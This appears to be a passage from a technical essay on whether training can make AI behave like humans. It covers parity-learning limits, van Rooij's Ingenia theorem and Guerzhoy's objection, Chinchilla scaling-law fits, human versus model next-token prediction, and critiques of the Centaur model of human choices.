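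Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues close this loophole by assuming that each averaged gradient has a tiny error, much smaller than a computer's rounding error. Under that assumption, the number of steps a gradient method needs grows exponentially with the number of bits. Without it, the answer is less clear. An earlier paper, *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), states the belief that gradient descent could learn a random parity in a feasible time from carefully designed starting parameters. Those parameters would have to work for every subset, so they would presumably have something like the elimination method built in.

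The difficulty also depends on the random choice of subset. If engineers know the subset in advance, they can design a network for it, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention one that solves the parity of all the bits. Human behaviour is also a single target, though it is extremely complicated and nobody can write it down. The parity result shows that some targets are out of reach for ordinary training, but not that human behaviour is one of them.

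### Training on the steps

A person who knew the subset would check its positions one at a time, keeping track of whether the count so far was odd or even. Parity becomes much easier to learn if the training data include these running results.

The first result is a copy of one of the 30 bits, so there are 30 possible targets instead of a billion. The bound on the informative part of the gradient therefore rises from G/32,768 to G/√30, or about 0.18G. Each later result depends only on the one before it and one more bit, so the number of possible targets stays small. The bound is an upper limit, so it doesn't guarantee that training will succeed, but it no longer rules out a useful gradient. Language models that write out their reasoning before answering, a practice called chain of thought, can break a problem up in the same way.

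Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed the benefit of training on intermediate answers, using small pictures of lines that sloped up or down. The network received several pictures at once and had to output the parity of their slopes. When they trained it on the final answer alone, it learned the task with one or two pictures but failed completely with three, even after 20,000 steps. When they also trained it on the slope in each picture, it learned the task with larger sets too, within 2,500 steps. An earlier team had attributed a similar failure to local minima, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues traced it to weak and noisy gradients.

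This remedy works only if someone has recorded the intermediate answers. Human writing contains many of them, for example in textbooks' worked solutions, but people also do a lot of thinking they never write down. It is unclear whether any behaviour that depends on this unrecorded thinking is as hard to learn as a random parity.

Parity itself is a poor candidate for such a gap, because people can't do it unaided either. To find a secret subset of 30 positions from examples, a person would need algebra and something to write on. Payment-card numbers contain a check digit computed from the other digits, but hardly anyone can tell at a glance whether a number is valid. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that human working memory is limited, so people often carry out algorithms with pen and paper. Learning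 may become easier if the data include what they write.

Leaving out the written steps can make the problem artificial. Guerzhoy's extreme example is a person who encrypts messages with a one-time pad, a random key used only once. No learner can predict the encrypted text without the key, but this isn't an interesting difference between people and machines.

The reply is weaker for mental processes that people can't describe. When someone senses that a friend is upset, the record contains at most the situation and the reaction. If the hidden steps in between combined like the bits in a parity, training on the reaction alone would fail. Object recognition also involves many steps that people can't report, yet networks have learned it well from photographs and labels, so hidden steps don't always prevent learning. Nobody seems to have shown that any particular human ability has the structure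 of a random parity.

A language model that can write and run code could also find the subset behind a secret parity indirectly, by writing an elimination program and running it on 40 examples. The model would have learned this method from human text through gradient descent, but the subset itself would come from running the program.

### The Ingenia theorem

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the much broader claim that no machine learning method, present or future, can learn human-like behaviour from data in a feasible amount of time.

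Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can use any conceivable learning method free of charge and can collect as many error-free examples of human behaviour as the chosen method requires. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so some program that behaves like people must exist.

A situation s is a string of up to n bits, so n measures how complex situations can be. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the smaller set that people might show in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, such that

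Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program does something a person might do. The fraction on the right is the score from choosing behaviours at random, and ε(n) is a small margin above it. The margin may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The learning method doesn't have to work every time. Its probability of success may be small and may also shrink, but no faster than the margin can.

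This standard is very easy to meet. If people might do any of 5 things out of 100, random choice scores 5%, so with n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², a program would pass with a score of 5.01%. The program also doesn't have to match how often people do each thing, so it could pass easily by always choosing the most common human behaviour, which would leave a large behavioural gap.

Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and set out to prove it intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. For n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits.

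The proof links AI-by-Learning to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved hard in 2022. The data are n-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to decide which is true.

Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could then use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

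1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and run Ingenia's method on them.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program is clearly better than a coin, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

For instance, suppose the method's programs beat a coin by five percentage points whenever a perfect program exists. On 10,000 fresh examples, such a program would get about 5,500 right, while a coin would get 5,000, give or take about 50. The two cases are easy to tell apart, so a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that neither fast method exists, a result they call the Ingenia theorem.

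Hirahara showed that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, including many in scheduling and route planning. Nobody has found a fast general method for any of these problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, but they haven't proved it. A reader's comment on *The subset parity learning problem* notes that the limits on learning parity from averages don't depend on any such unproven assumption.

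Van Rooij and colleagues consider it astronomically unlikely that any system built in the next few decades will be anything like a human mind, and they call current systems "decoys". When a system seems human-like, they suspect that the tests weren't strict enough. They extend the argument to separate capacities, such as language and reasoning. They also reject the idea of building a mind piece by piece because, they argue, nobody could then put the pieces together in a feasible time.

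### Any distribution or the human one

Guerzhoy objects that the proof uses the same symbol for two different things. In the description of Ingenia's task, the data come from the distribution of human behaviour in various situations, but in the reduction they may come from any distribution that a fast program can sample from. The first step of the procedure above therefore runs Ingenia's method on strings and labels that may have nothing to do with people, and a method that learns human behaviour needn't work on those.

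The proof is valid for a method that has to work on every such distribution, but then it shows only that no fast method can learn every function that a fast program can compute. Guerzhoy points out that computer scientists have known this since the 1980s.

The argument must contain an error, because the same proof would make much easier tasks intractable too. One could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs, without changing the mathematics, yet networks have learned to classify those photographs. Guerzhoy's clearest case is sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A program only has to average the pixels and compare the result with 128, which it can easily learn to do from examples.

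The underlying mistake is to confuse a whole class of problems with one member of it. Guerzhoy illustrates this with SAT, the problem of deciding whether true and false values can be assigned to variables so that a list of logical conditions is satisfied. SAT is hard in general, but there is a fast method for lists in which every condition involves only two variables. Showing that a particular list is hard therefore requires examining that list. Likewise, a theorem about the worst distribution doesn't show how hard the actual distribution of human behaviour is to learn.

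Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that human behaviour is varied enough to include the worst cases. They stress that people can think about an unlimited range of situations and can in principle carry out any computation with pen and paper. Their paper and a social-media post by van Rooij also imply that it matters that the theorem covers only distributions a fast program can sample from. But Guerzhoy notes that this restriction still allows meaningless strings that no person would produce.

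Guerzhoy adds that human behaviour is highly structured. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess. The known examples of unlearnable data include the outputs of cryptographic hash functions, which are designed to be impractical to reverse. Nobody has shown that such functions arise naturally in human behaviour. When people do carry out complicated algorithms, computer code for those algorithms probably already exists, and including it in the training data could make the algorithms much easier to learn. A proof that human behaviour is almost arbitrary in the relevant sense would be very interesting, Guerzhoy writes, but van Rooij and colleagues don't give one.

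Every learning method also has inductive biases, which are tendencies to favour some patterns over others. The bent-line network learned much faster once its design included the assumption that the same calculation applied at every point. That assumption suited the task, but it would be useless for a random parity. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch online magazine, reports a talk in which van Rooij and colleagues presented their theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Even if the theorem is that general, the right assumptions might make human behaviour learnable, and it is an open question whether engineers have found them or ever will.

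Van Rooij and colleagues reason that because Ingenia works under ideal conditions, the task real engineers face must be at least as hard as Ingenia's. Guerzhoy replies that conditions such as perfect data make Ingenia's task easier in some ways, but requiring success on arbitrary distributions may make it harder. The difficulty of Ingenia's task therefore doesn't set a minimum for the difficulty of the real one.

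This objection seems to refute the claimed proof that human-like AI is infeasible. Guerzhoy acknowledges that it doesn't prove human-like AI is feasible. The distribution of human behaviour might still be intractable to learn, and a proof would need a precise mathematical description of that distribution, which nobody has.

### The 2026 restatement

Van Rooij and Guest repeated the theorem in a short article, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026). They write that the sun will die before machine learning produces human-level AI. The article doesn't mention Guerzhoy's objection, and the team doesn't seem to have published an answer elsewhere.

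The wording became more cautious before publication. The preprint stated that AI systems "cannot possibly approximate" human cognition and behaviour in any reliable way, while the published article states that they "cannot realistically approximate" them in any reliable "domain-general" way. The preprint also ruled out any tractable account of broad human capacities from machine learning, whereas the published article says there is no good reason to expect one. These changes make the claims easier to defend but don't address which distribution the theorem covers.

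A footnote in the preprint allows that AI systems may mimic human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks". The chess program Maia is presumably one example. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so choosing at random would match the human move around 3% of the time, while Maia matches it more than half the time. This is far above the standard in the Ingenia theorem, though van Rooij and colleagues wrote in 2024 that existing systems fail to meet even that low standard.

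The exception also makes the claim hard to test. Every experiment uses a limited set of situations, so a defender can call any success well-circumscribed. The theorem describes how the difficulty grows with n but doesn't specify how complex situations must be before learning becomes infeasible. Van Rooij and colleagues place everyday human situations beyond that point, but the proof doesn't establish this empirical judgement.

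Steady progress is some evidence that a task is not like a random parity, since the parity networks in the 30-bit experiment never rose above chance. But average performance could improve even if training is making no progress on some part of human behaviour.

A part of human behaviour that gradient descent can't learn would be hard to notice. Suppose a person's yes-or-no answers followed a secret parity of 30 details of the situation. The answers would be perfectly predictable, so their entropy would be zero. A network stuck at 50% for each answer would have a cross-entropy of 0.693, all of it divergence. A discriminator trained by gradient descent would face the same parity problem, so it probably couldn't tell the network's random answers from the person's. An engineer who saw the loss level off at 0.693 couldn't tell from the loss alone whether the person was unpredictable or gradient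 descent had failed to find the pattern.

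## How fast prediction error falls as models grow

A language model's loss keeps falling as developers enlarge the model, so nobody can observe the floor directly. Researchers estimate it by training models of many sizes on different amounts of text, recording the final losses and fitting a curve. The best-known curve is the one that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters:

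L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the average loss per token (a word or piece of a word), N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues identify with the entropy of natural text. A/N^a is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss due to limited training. The constants A and B set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents a and b determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

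A model's cross-entropy on human writing is the entropy of that writing plus the model's divergence from it. If E is that entropy, the other two terms in the formula add up to the divergence, and we can read the formula as forecasting how fast training closes the behavioural gap in writing.

### Two fits to the same experiments

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and found that the published formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the exponents too much, and their fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values. The table compares Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded fit with the corrected one. It also gives the value of each term for Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model they built to test their advice and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

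| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Model-size term | 406.4/N^0.339 | 482.0/N^0.348 |
| Data term | 410.7/D^0.285 | 2085.4/D^0.366 |
| Model-size term for Chinchilla | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Data term for Chinchilla | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.921 | 1.974 |

The two predicted losses differ by less than 3%, but correcting the fitting mistake reduces the estimated gap between Chinchilla and human writing by almost a third, from 0.227 to 0.157.

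### The price of a smaller gap

Both exponents in the corrected fit are close to 0.35. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports 0.353 for a different collection of web text, assuming the two exponents are equal. With an exponent of 0.35, doubling the parameter count cuts the model-size term by only about 22%. Halving the term takes about 7 times as many parameters (2^(1/0.35)).

Enlarging the model alone leaves the data term where it was, so developers have to increase both. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, which makes the bill grow much faster than either:

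| Both terms fall to | Parameters | Training tokens | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 7 times | 7 times | 52 times |
| One tenth | 720 times | 720 times | 520,000 times |
| One hundredth | 520,000 times | 520,000 times | 270 billion times |

Cutting Chinchilla's gap to a tenth of its size would take a model with about 50 trillion parameters and 1,000 trillion tokens of training text. For comparison, *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) puts the training data of Meta's large model Llama 3 at up to 15 trillion words.

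According to the formula, a model with enough parameters and data can get arbitrarily close to E, but no finite model reaches it. Even a small gap per token can be easy to detect, because divergence adds up along a text. At 0.157 per token, a 20-token sentence has a total divergence of 3.14. An ideal judge, who knows both distributions exactly and starts out undecided, would typically put the odds that a person wrote a human-written sentence of that length at about 23 to 1 (e^3.14). After a few hundred tokens, the judge would be practically certain. Keeping the total divergence to 1 over 1,000 tokens would take about 1.9 million times Chinchilla's parameters and training data. Real judges are far from ideal, so a model can fool them at a far smaller scale.

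### Whether the formula still holds

The main practical advice, to increase model size and data in roughly equal proportion, still holds. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms it under several changes to the original analysis. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies the same formula to models that refine a whole passage over many rounds instead of writing one token at a time. The exponents are similar, although these models need more data for their size.

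Other formulas often predict the loss more accurately than Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) uses 245 of their results and finds that general-purpose curve-fitting methods match them better than the formula does, though the estimates of how loss falls with computation hardly change. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different way of combining the effects of size and data, which in one test reduced the error in extrapolating to larger models by about two thirds. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports better forecasts than Hoffmann and colleagues' formula at up to 1,000 times the computation of the runs used for fitting.

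The floor is much less certain than the downward trend. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) describes 117 training runs on computer code. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives an irreducible loss of 0.22 for these runs, while a rival formula gives zero. The rival fits slightly better, with an average error of 0.82% against 1.03%, but zero is hard to believe because it would mean that a perfect predictor could foresee every variable name a programmer chooses.

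The fitted values also depend on the choice of training runs. If every run uses the same number of tokens per parameter, the two terms shrink together and are hard to tell apart. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) compares two sets of runs on Wikipedia text, which give fitted values of 239 and 4.26 million for A.

*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (October 2026), a paper on training with long documents, adds a third shrinking term to the formula. The extended formula predicts the loss of a model more than three times as large as any used to fit it, but the paper presents it as a "finite-range empirical law" and not as a description of what happens in the limit. Similarly, there is good evidence that the gap shrinks steadily over the range researchers have tested, but the optimistic argument that it shrinks to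 zero is an extrapolation.

Even a perfectly estimated floor might not equal the entropy of human text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that the lowest achievable loss is the entropy of the text, which scaling can't change. But the fitted E is only the level that trained models seem to be approaching, so it would also include the extra loss from any pattern that gradient descent can't learn.

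### People and small models at the same task

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested whether people predict text better than models do. They ran two experiments, paying staff and advisers of their laboratory and members of a Facebook group to take part.

In one experiment, 60 participants guessed the next token at each point in random passages from web pages, seeing the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text, and even GPT-Neo-125M, with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every participant. Practice didn't seem to help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

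Part of this difference comes from how models divide text into tokens, a system the participants hadn't studied. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They also cite an earlier study of a podcast transcript, in which the pooled guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time and GPT-2 was right 36% of the time.

Models are trained to give every possible token a probability, so accuracy isn't quite the right comparison. But nobody can state 50,000 probabilities, so Shlegeris and colleagues estimated people's loss indirectly. In the other experiment, 54 participants saw the beginning of a text and two candidates for the next token, the real one and one generated by a small version of GPT-2. They estimated how likely it was that a given candidate was the real one, choosing from eleven probabilities between 1% and 99%. With enough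 of these comparisons, it is possible to estimate the probability people give the real token. For example, if the real token had only two rivals, and people thought the first was half as likely as the real token and the second a quarter as likely, they would be giving the real token a probability of 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 57%.

People also did worse than the small GPT-2 here, but this result is weaker evidence. It rests on 1,640 comparisons covering only 120 real tokens. Some participants found the scoring confusing, and cross-entropy heavily penalises overconfidence. When the researchers rounded all the answers more coarsely, the models' losses rose sharply while people's hardly changed, which suggests people weren't making fine distinctions. Shlegeris and colleagues conclude that some people might beat small models with enough practice, but that even the best would be very unlikely to beat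 much larger ones. Nobody has trained at this task for years, as chess masters do at chess, so the human limit is unknown.

GPT-2 could predict text better than people can, even though it wrote much less coherent text. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to know how likely all of them are. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model may predict better than people because of its wider general knowledge and still be poor at planning.

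Prediction tests also keep errors from compounding, because the model continues from the real token after every wrong guess. When it writes, it continues from its own words, so an early mistake can lead it into a kind of text that people never produce (a distribution shift).

### The figure of 0.7 bits

Gwern's essay put the human level at about 0.7 bits per character, which would mean GPT-3 still had some way to go. Around 1950 Claude Shannon asked two people to guess a text letter by letter and estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. In 1978 Cover and King had people bet on each next letter and estimated it at about 1.3. Several later estimates are higher. Gwern used his judgement to choose a number near the bottom of this range, because he thought such studies underestimate the ability of people, who get little practice and see only a few kinds of text.

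The main objection is that Shannon wanted to know how predictable English is, and used people as a stand-in for a perfect predictor. A low estimate of the entropy therefore doesn't show that people predict well.

Whether the human level is 0.7 or 1.3 bits per character makes a large difference. Tokens in web text average about 4.5 characters, so 0.7 bits per character is 3.15 bits per token, equivalent to choosing among 2^3.15, or about 9, equally likely tokens. At 1.3 bits per character, the choice would be among about 58. On a large mixed collection of text, Shlegeris and colleagues measured 29 for GPT-Neo-125M and 12.5 for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. People would therefore beat both models at 0.7 bits and lose to both at 1.3. The comparison is rough because it mixes different texts, but it shows that we can't use the 0.7 figure to determine whether models have passed people.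 The guessing experiment, which tested people and models on the same text, is better evidence that they have.

### Better prediction, less human expectations

If lowering a model's loss generally made it more like people, the models that predict text best should also have the most human-like expectations. Oh and Linzen tested this using reading times. People read a word more slowly when they don't expect it, so a model with human-like expectations should give low probabilities to the words that slow readers down.

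Up to about 2022, models with a lower loss matched human reading times better. The relationship has reversed with more powerful models, both in experiments where people press a key to reveal each word and in those that track their eyes. Oh and Linzen cite a study in which models trained on only about two billion tokens matched reading times best.

Oh and Linzen attribute the gap between large models and human readers to the models' superhuman memory. Given "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model will probably be confident that the next word is "Tupelo", while many readers don't know this and just expect the name of a city. Models also have nearly perfect recall of what came earlier in a text. When a passage repeats, they predict the second occurrence almost with certainty, but readers speed up much less than they would if they remembered it word for word. Sentences like "The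 old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, confuse people badly but large models only slightly. Oh and Linzen acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary and mostly correlational, and they call for experiments that vary readers' knowledge and memory directly.

This finding doesn't refute the argument that engineers can use training to remove any gap they measure. The loss compares the model with the people who wrote the text. Unlike readers, those writers know how their sentences will continue. A model that matched writers perfectly would have to differ from readers, so we shouldn't expect training on one group's behaviour to reproduce the other's.

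Oh and Linzen's remedies show how the two targets conflict. They suggest training on far less text, weakening the model's memory of earlier words, or spreading out its predictions, for example by dividing every logit by the same number greater than 1. If the model is choosing between two words and gives one a 90% probability, dividing by 2 lowers that to 75%. Spreading out the predictions can bring the model closer to human readers even where it makes the model worse at predicting the actual text.

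### Human errors and prime factors

One can argue that better prediction of human text eventually means better prediction of human mistakes, which counts against the hope that enough pre-training on text would produce superintelligence. Suppose that 80% of the texts that name Australia's capital correctly say Canberra, and 20% say Sydney. A weak model that gives each city 50% has a loss of 0.693. As its probability for Canberra rises to 80%, the loss falls to 0.500, and the model becomes both better at predicting the texts and more accurate about the capital. But if the probability rises to 95%, the loss goes back up to 0.640. Training will therefore pull a model that is more accurate than the texts back towards the human error rate. The model can use clues about whether an author is careful, but it still has to predict the mistakes of careless authors.

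The same applies to things nobody knows. If a text begins "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is", the likely continuation in today's writing is speculation or a statement that there is no cure, so a model that could derive the cure would raise its loss by predicting that answer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, instead emphasizes in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting all the text on the internet can require abilities that even the cleverest person who wrote any of it doesn't have. His example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The person who writes "8633, 89, 97" only has to multiply 89 by 97, but anyone predicting the rest of the line from "8633" has to find its factors, which is much harder. For very large primes, there is no known practical way to do this on ordinary computers.

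These two arguments are compatible. A perfect predictor would need superhuman ability to foresee the prime factors, but when writing its own text it would name Sydney as often as people do. Its writing would match people's, though the calculation behind it might be nothing like human thought. This would close the behavioural gap, but it would disappoint anyone who hoped that text prediction alone would produce reliably true statements.

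*Quick thoughts on language models* accepts that perfect next-token prediction would require far superhuman ability, but argues that scaling current methods may not bring models close to it. Lists of large numbers and their prime factors are a tiny fraction of all text, so never learning to factor barely raises a model's average loss. Gradient descent would also have to find a method of factoring from examples that show only the answers, which may be as hopeless as learning to compute the parity of a secret subset of bits.

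## Training models directly on records of human behaviour

Training on text teaches a model to match writers, who are only one of the groups it might need to resemble. Psychologists have also recorded the individual choices people make in controlled experiments, and engineers can train a model to predict those choices using cross-entropy loss. The optimistic argument should be most likely to work here, because the part of the loss above human entropy is the behavioural gap.

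### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) made the largest attempt so far in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text to form Psych-101, a collection of about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, including the instructions, every choice and its outcome. Many of the tasks are "bandits", in which people choose repeatedly between options that pay out like slot machines. Others involve memory, planning or sorting things into categories.

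Binz and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from other data. They left Llama's own parameters alone and added a small correction to its layers. Where a layer turns an input X into XW, with W a table of learned numbers, the corrected version computes

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂.

Gradient descent adjusts only L₁ and L₂, while α, which sets the strength of the correction, stays fixed. L₁ has eight columns and L₂ has eight rows, so if W had 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the correction would add 16,000 numbers to W's million. Across the whole model, the additions came to 0.15% of Llama's parameters. Binz and colleagues calculated the loss only on participants' responses, not on the instructions. A single pass through the data took about five days on one graphics processor. Longer training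 led to overfitting, in which the model fitted the training participants better but new participants worse.

The result, Centaur, learned from 90% of the participants in each experiment. On the other 10%, its average loss was 0.44 per response, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for each task. These losses mean that Llama typically gave a probability of 56% to the choice a person made, and Centaur gave it 64%. Part of Centaur's 0.44 is irreducible loss, so its behavioural gap is smaller than that. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The comparison is a little unfair to those models, because Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all participants, while psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately.

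Binz and colleagues also tried experiments that were missing from the training data:

| New experiment | Centaur's loss | Llama's loss | Specialised model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar planning task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A bandit with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on three kinds of experiment that were missing from its training data, Psych-101. The first replaced the spaceships in the original story with magic carpets. The second was a bandit task with three options, whereas Psych-101 includes only bandits with two options or more than three. The third tested logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of Psych-101. Fine-tuning improved the model's predictions in all three cases, so some of what Centaur learned carries over to new situations.

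Centaur improved on Llama, but it may have predicted people's answers to the reasoning questions no better than chance. The questions came from the American law school admission test, which normally offers five answers per question. If every question in the experiment had five options, a model that gave each option a 20% probability would have a loss of ln 5, or 1.61, and Centaur's loss was no lower.

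Binz and colleagues report that Centaur also predicted people's behaviour well in six other new kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games, whereas smaller models and models without fine-tuning didn't do so consistently. Centaur's uncertainty helped to explain how long people took to respond, though the model was trained to predict only their choices.

### Predicting the next choice and playing alone

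During training, Centaur always predicts the next choice from a real participant's history, just as language models in prediction tests continue from the real text. But when Centaur simulates a participant, it has to continue from its own earlier choices.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model that predicts people's choices well may not behave like them when it makes its own. Suppose the better of two slot machines becomes the worse one halfway through a game of 100 rounds. A player chooses machine 1 for 55 rounds, notices the change and chooses machine 2 for the other 45. A model that always predicts a repeat of the player's last choice will be right 98 times out of 99. If the model plays the game itself, starting with machine 1, it will never switch.

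Binz and colleagues let Centaur play alone in a few experiments, with encouraging results. One was the horizon task, a bandit task in which players get either one or six free choices after some practice rounds. Players with six choices have more reason to explore, because they can use what they learn. Centaur earned an average reward of 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8, and explored uncertain options about as much as people did. In a planning task, its runs also reproduced the mixture of strategies found among people rather than a single average strategy.

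Namazova and colleagues also ran the horizon task and reached a less favourable conclusion. They measured how often Centaur chose the better machine at each point in the game. Unlike people, Centaur barely changed its behaviour with the number of choices left, and it didn't shift from exploring early to choosing the better machine later. Both results could be correct, because a player can earn a human-like total without a human-like pattern of choices.

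In the game where the better machine changes, Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did, but when it played alone, it adapted only weakly to the change. In some runs it kept choosing the same machine throughout. Llama's play was closer to the target pattern. However, this comparison used data from a simple mathematical model of learning instead of people, so it is weaker evidence about human behaviour than the horizon task.

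Their last test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Centaur hadn't been trained on. Players sort cards by colour, shape or number, work out the hidden rule from feedback and adjust when it changes without warning. Centaur made far more errors than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one. A specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did and played more like them.

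### How small errors add up

Engineers who train robots and self-driving cars by imitation have long had the same problem. If a system has a 1% chance of deviating from human behaviour at each step, it will complete 100 steps without deviating only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). After it deviates, it is in a situation that may never occur in the human data, which is a form of distribution shift. It may make more mistakes there.

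In the worst case, the system never recovers from its first deviation, and every step from then on is bad. On average, about 37 of the 100 steps will be bad, compared with about 0.5 in a run of ten steps. Making the run ten times longer therefore produces about 70 times as many bad steps. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the total harm from an imitator's mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps.

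Most real errors are less disastrous. People also make slips, so records of their behaviour include examples of recovery. A model that matched the human distribution exactly after every human history would never leave the range of human histories, so errors compound only because the match is imperfect.

A common remedy in robotics is to let the imitator act, record where it ends up and ask a human expert what to do from there. An engineer could do something similar for a simulated participant by showing people the model's choices so far and asking them to continue. But a person who takes over a game at round 40 may not act like someone who has played from the start.

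### Choice histories as a shortcut

The slot-machine example suggests that Centaur may predict people mainly from their habits. People often repeat or alternate their choices, and a model can use these patterns to predict them while making little use of information about the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from these patterns. Centaur still beat specialised models when the researchers removed the task description, but in other tasks it did worse than such models when they removed the history of choices.

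Researchers at Zhejiang University went further in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), using four tasks on which Centaur had performed especially well. They tested it with the instructions deleted, with everything except the choices deleted, and with the instructions replaced by an order to output the letter J every time. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when it had only the choices. The researchers conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions.

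The third version is weaker evidence against Centaur than it seems. Centaur's task is to predict what a participant will do next, and the transcript after the instruction to always choose J shows a participant who doesn't always choose it. A person who read the transcript would also expect the participant to keep disobeying. Centaur's predictions got significantly worse in every altered version, so it does make some use of the task description.

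People have habits, and a good imitator should reproduce them. But relying on them too heavily causes trouble when a model simulates a participant, because its choices must then follow from its own past choices rather than a human's. This could explain why Centaur predicted choices well in the changing game yet sometimes failed to change machines.

Other critics found behaviour far outside the human range. O'Grady (2025), in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, reported tests by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues in which Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. It also gave reaction times of one millisecond. Oh and Linzen attributed the difference between large language models and human readers to a similarly superhuman memory. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that nothing in the model's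 design imposes basic human limits, so it behaves implausibly when researchers make simple changes to an experiment. The critique adds that a model can predict behaviour without explaining it.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, also object to treating similar behaviour as evidence of a similar mental process. They gave other language models a description of the planning task mentioned above, but did not fine-tune them on human choices. These models fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Training on ten million human choices may therefore be unnecessary for predicting people well, at least on this task.

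Whether a model has the same mental processes as people matters less for the optimistic argument than for psychology, because the argument's conclusion is only that the model will behave like people. But two processes that give the same answers in some situations may give different answers in others. Differences in process are therefore a reason to doubt the premise that a trained model will keep behaving like people in new situations.

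Binz and colleagues acknowledged in their original paper that Psych-101 covers mostly Western, educated participants and only experiments that can be put into words. They also noted that its transcripts lack details, such as age and personality, that might help to predict individuals' behaviour. Binz gave Namazova and colleagues feedback on how to use and evaluate Centaur. Binz's team hadn't answered Live Science's questions about the Zhejiang criticism by the time its article appeared.

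### Equal scores, different actions

Two of Centaur's creators, Rmus and Griffiths, later worked on a test to expose such differences. *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Process Turing Test", in which a judge looks at how a player goes about a task as well as at the final score.

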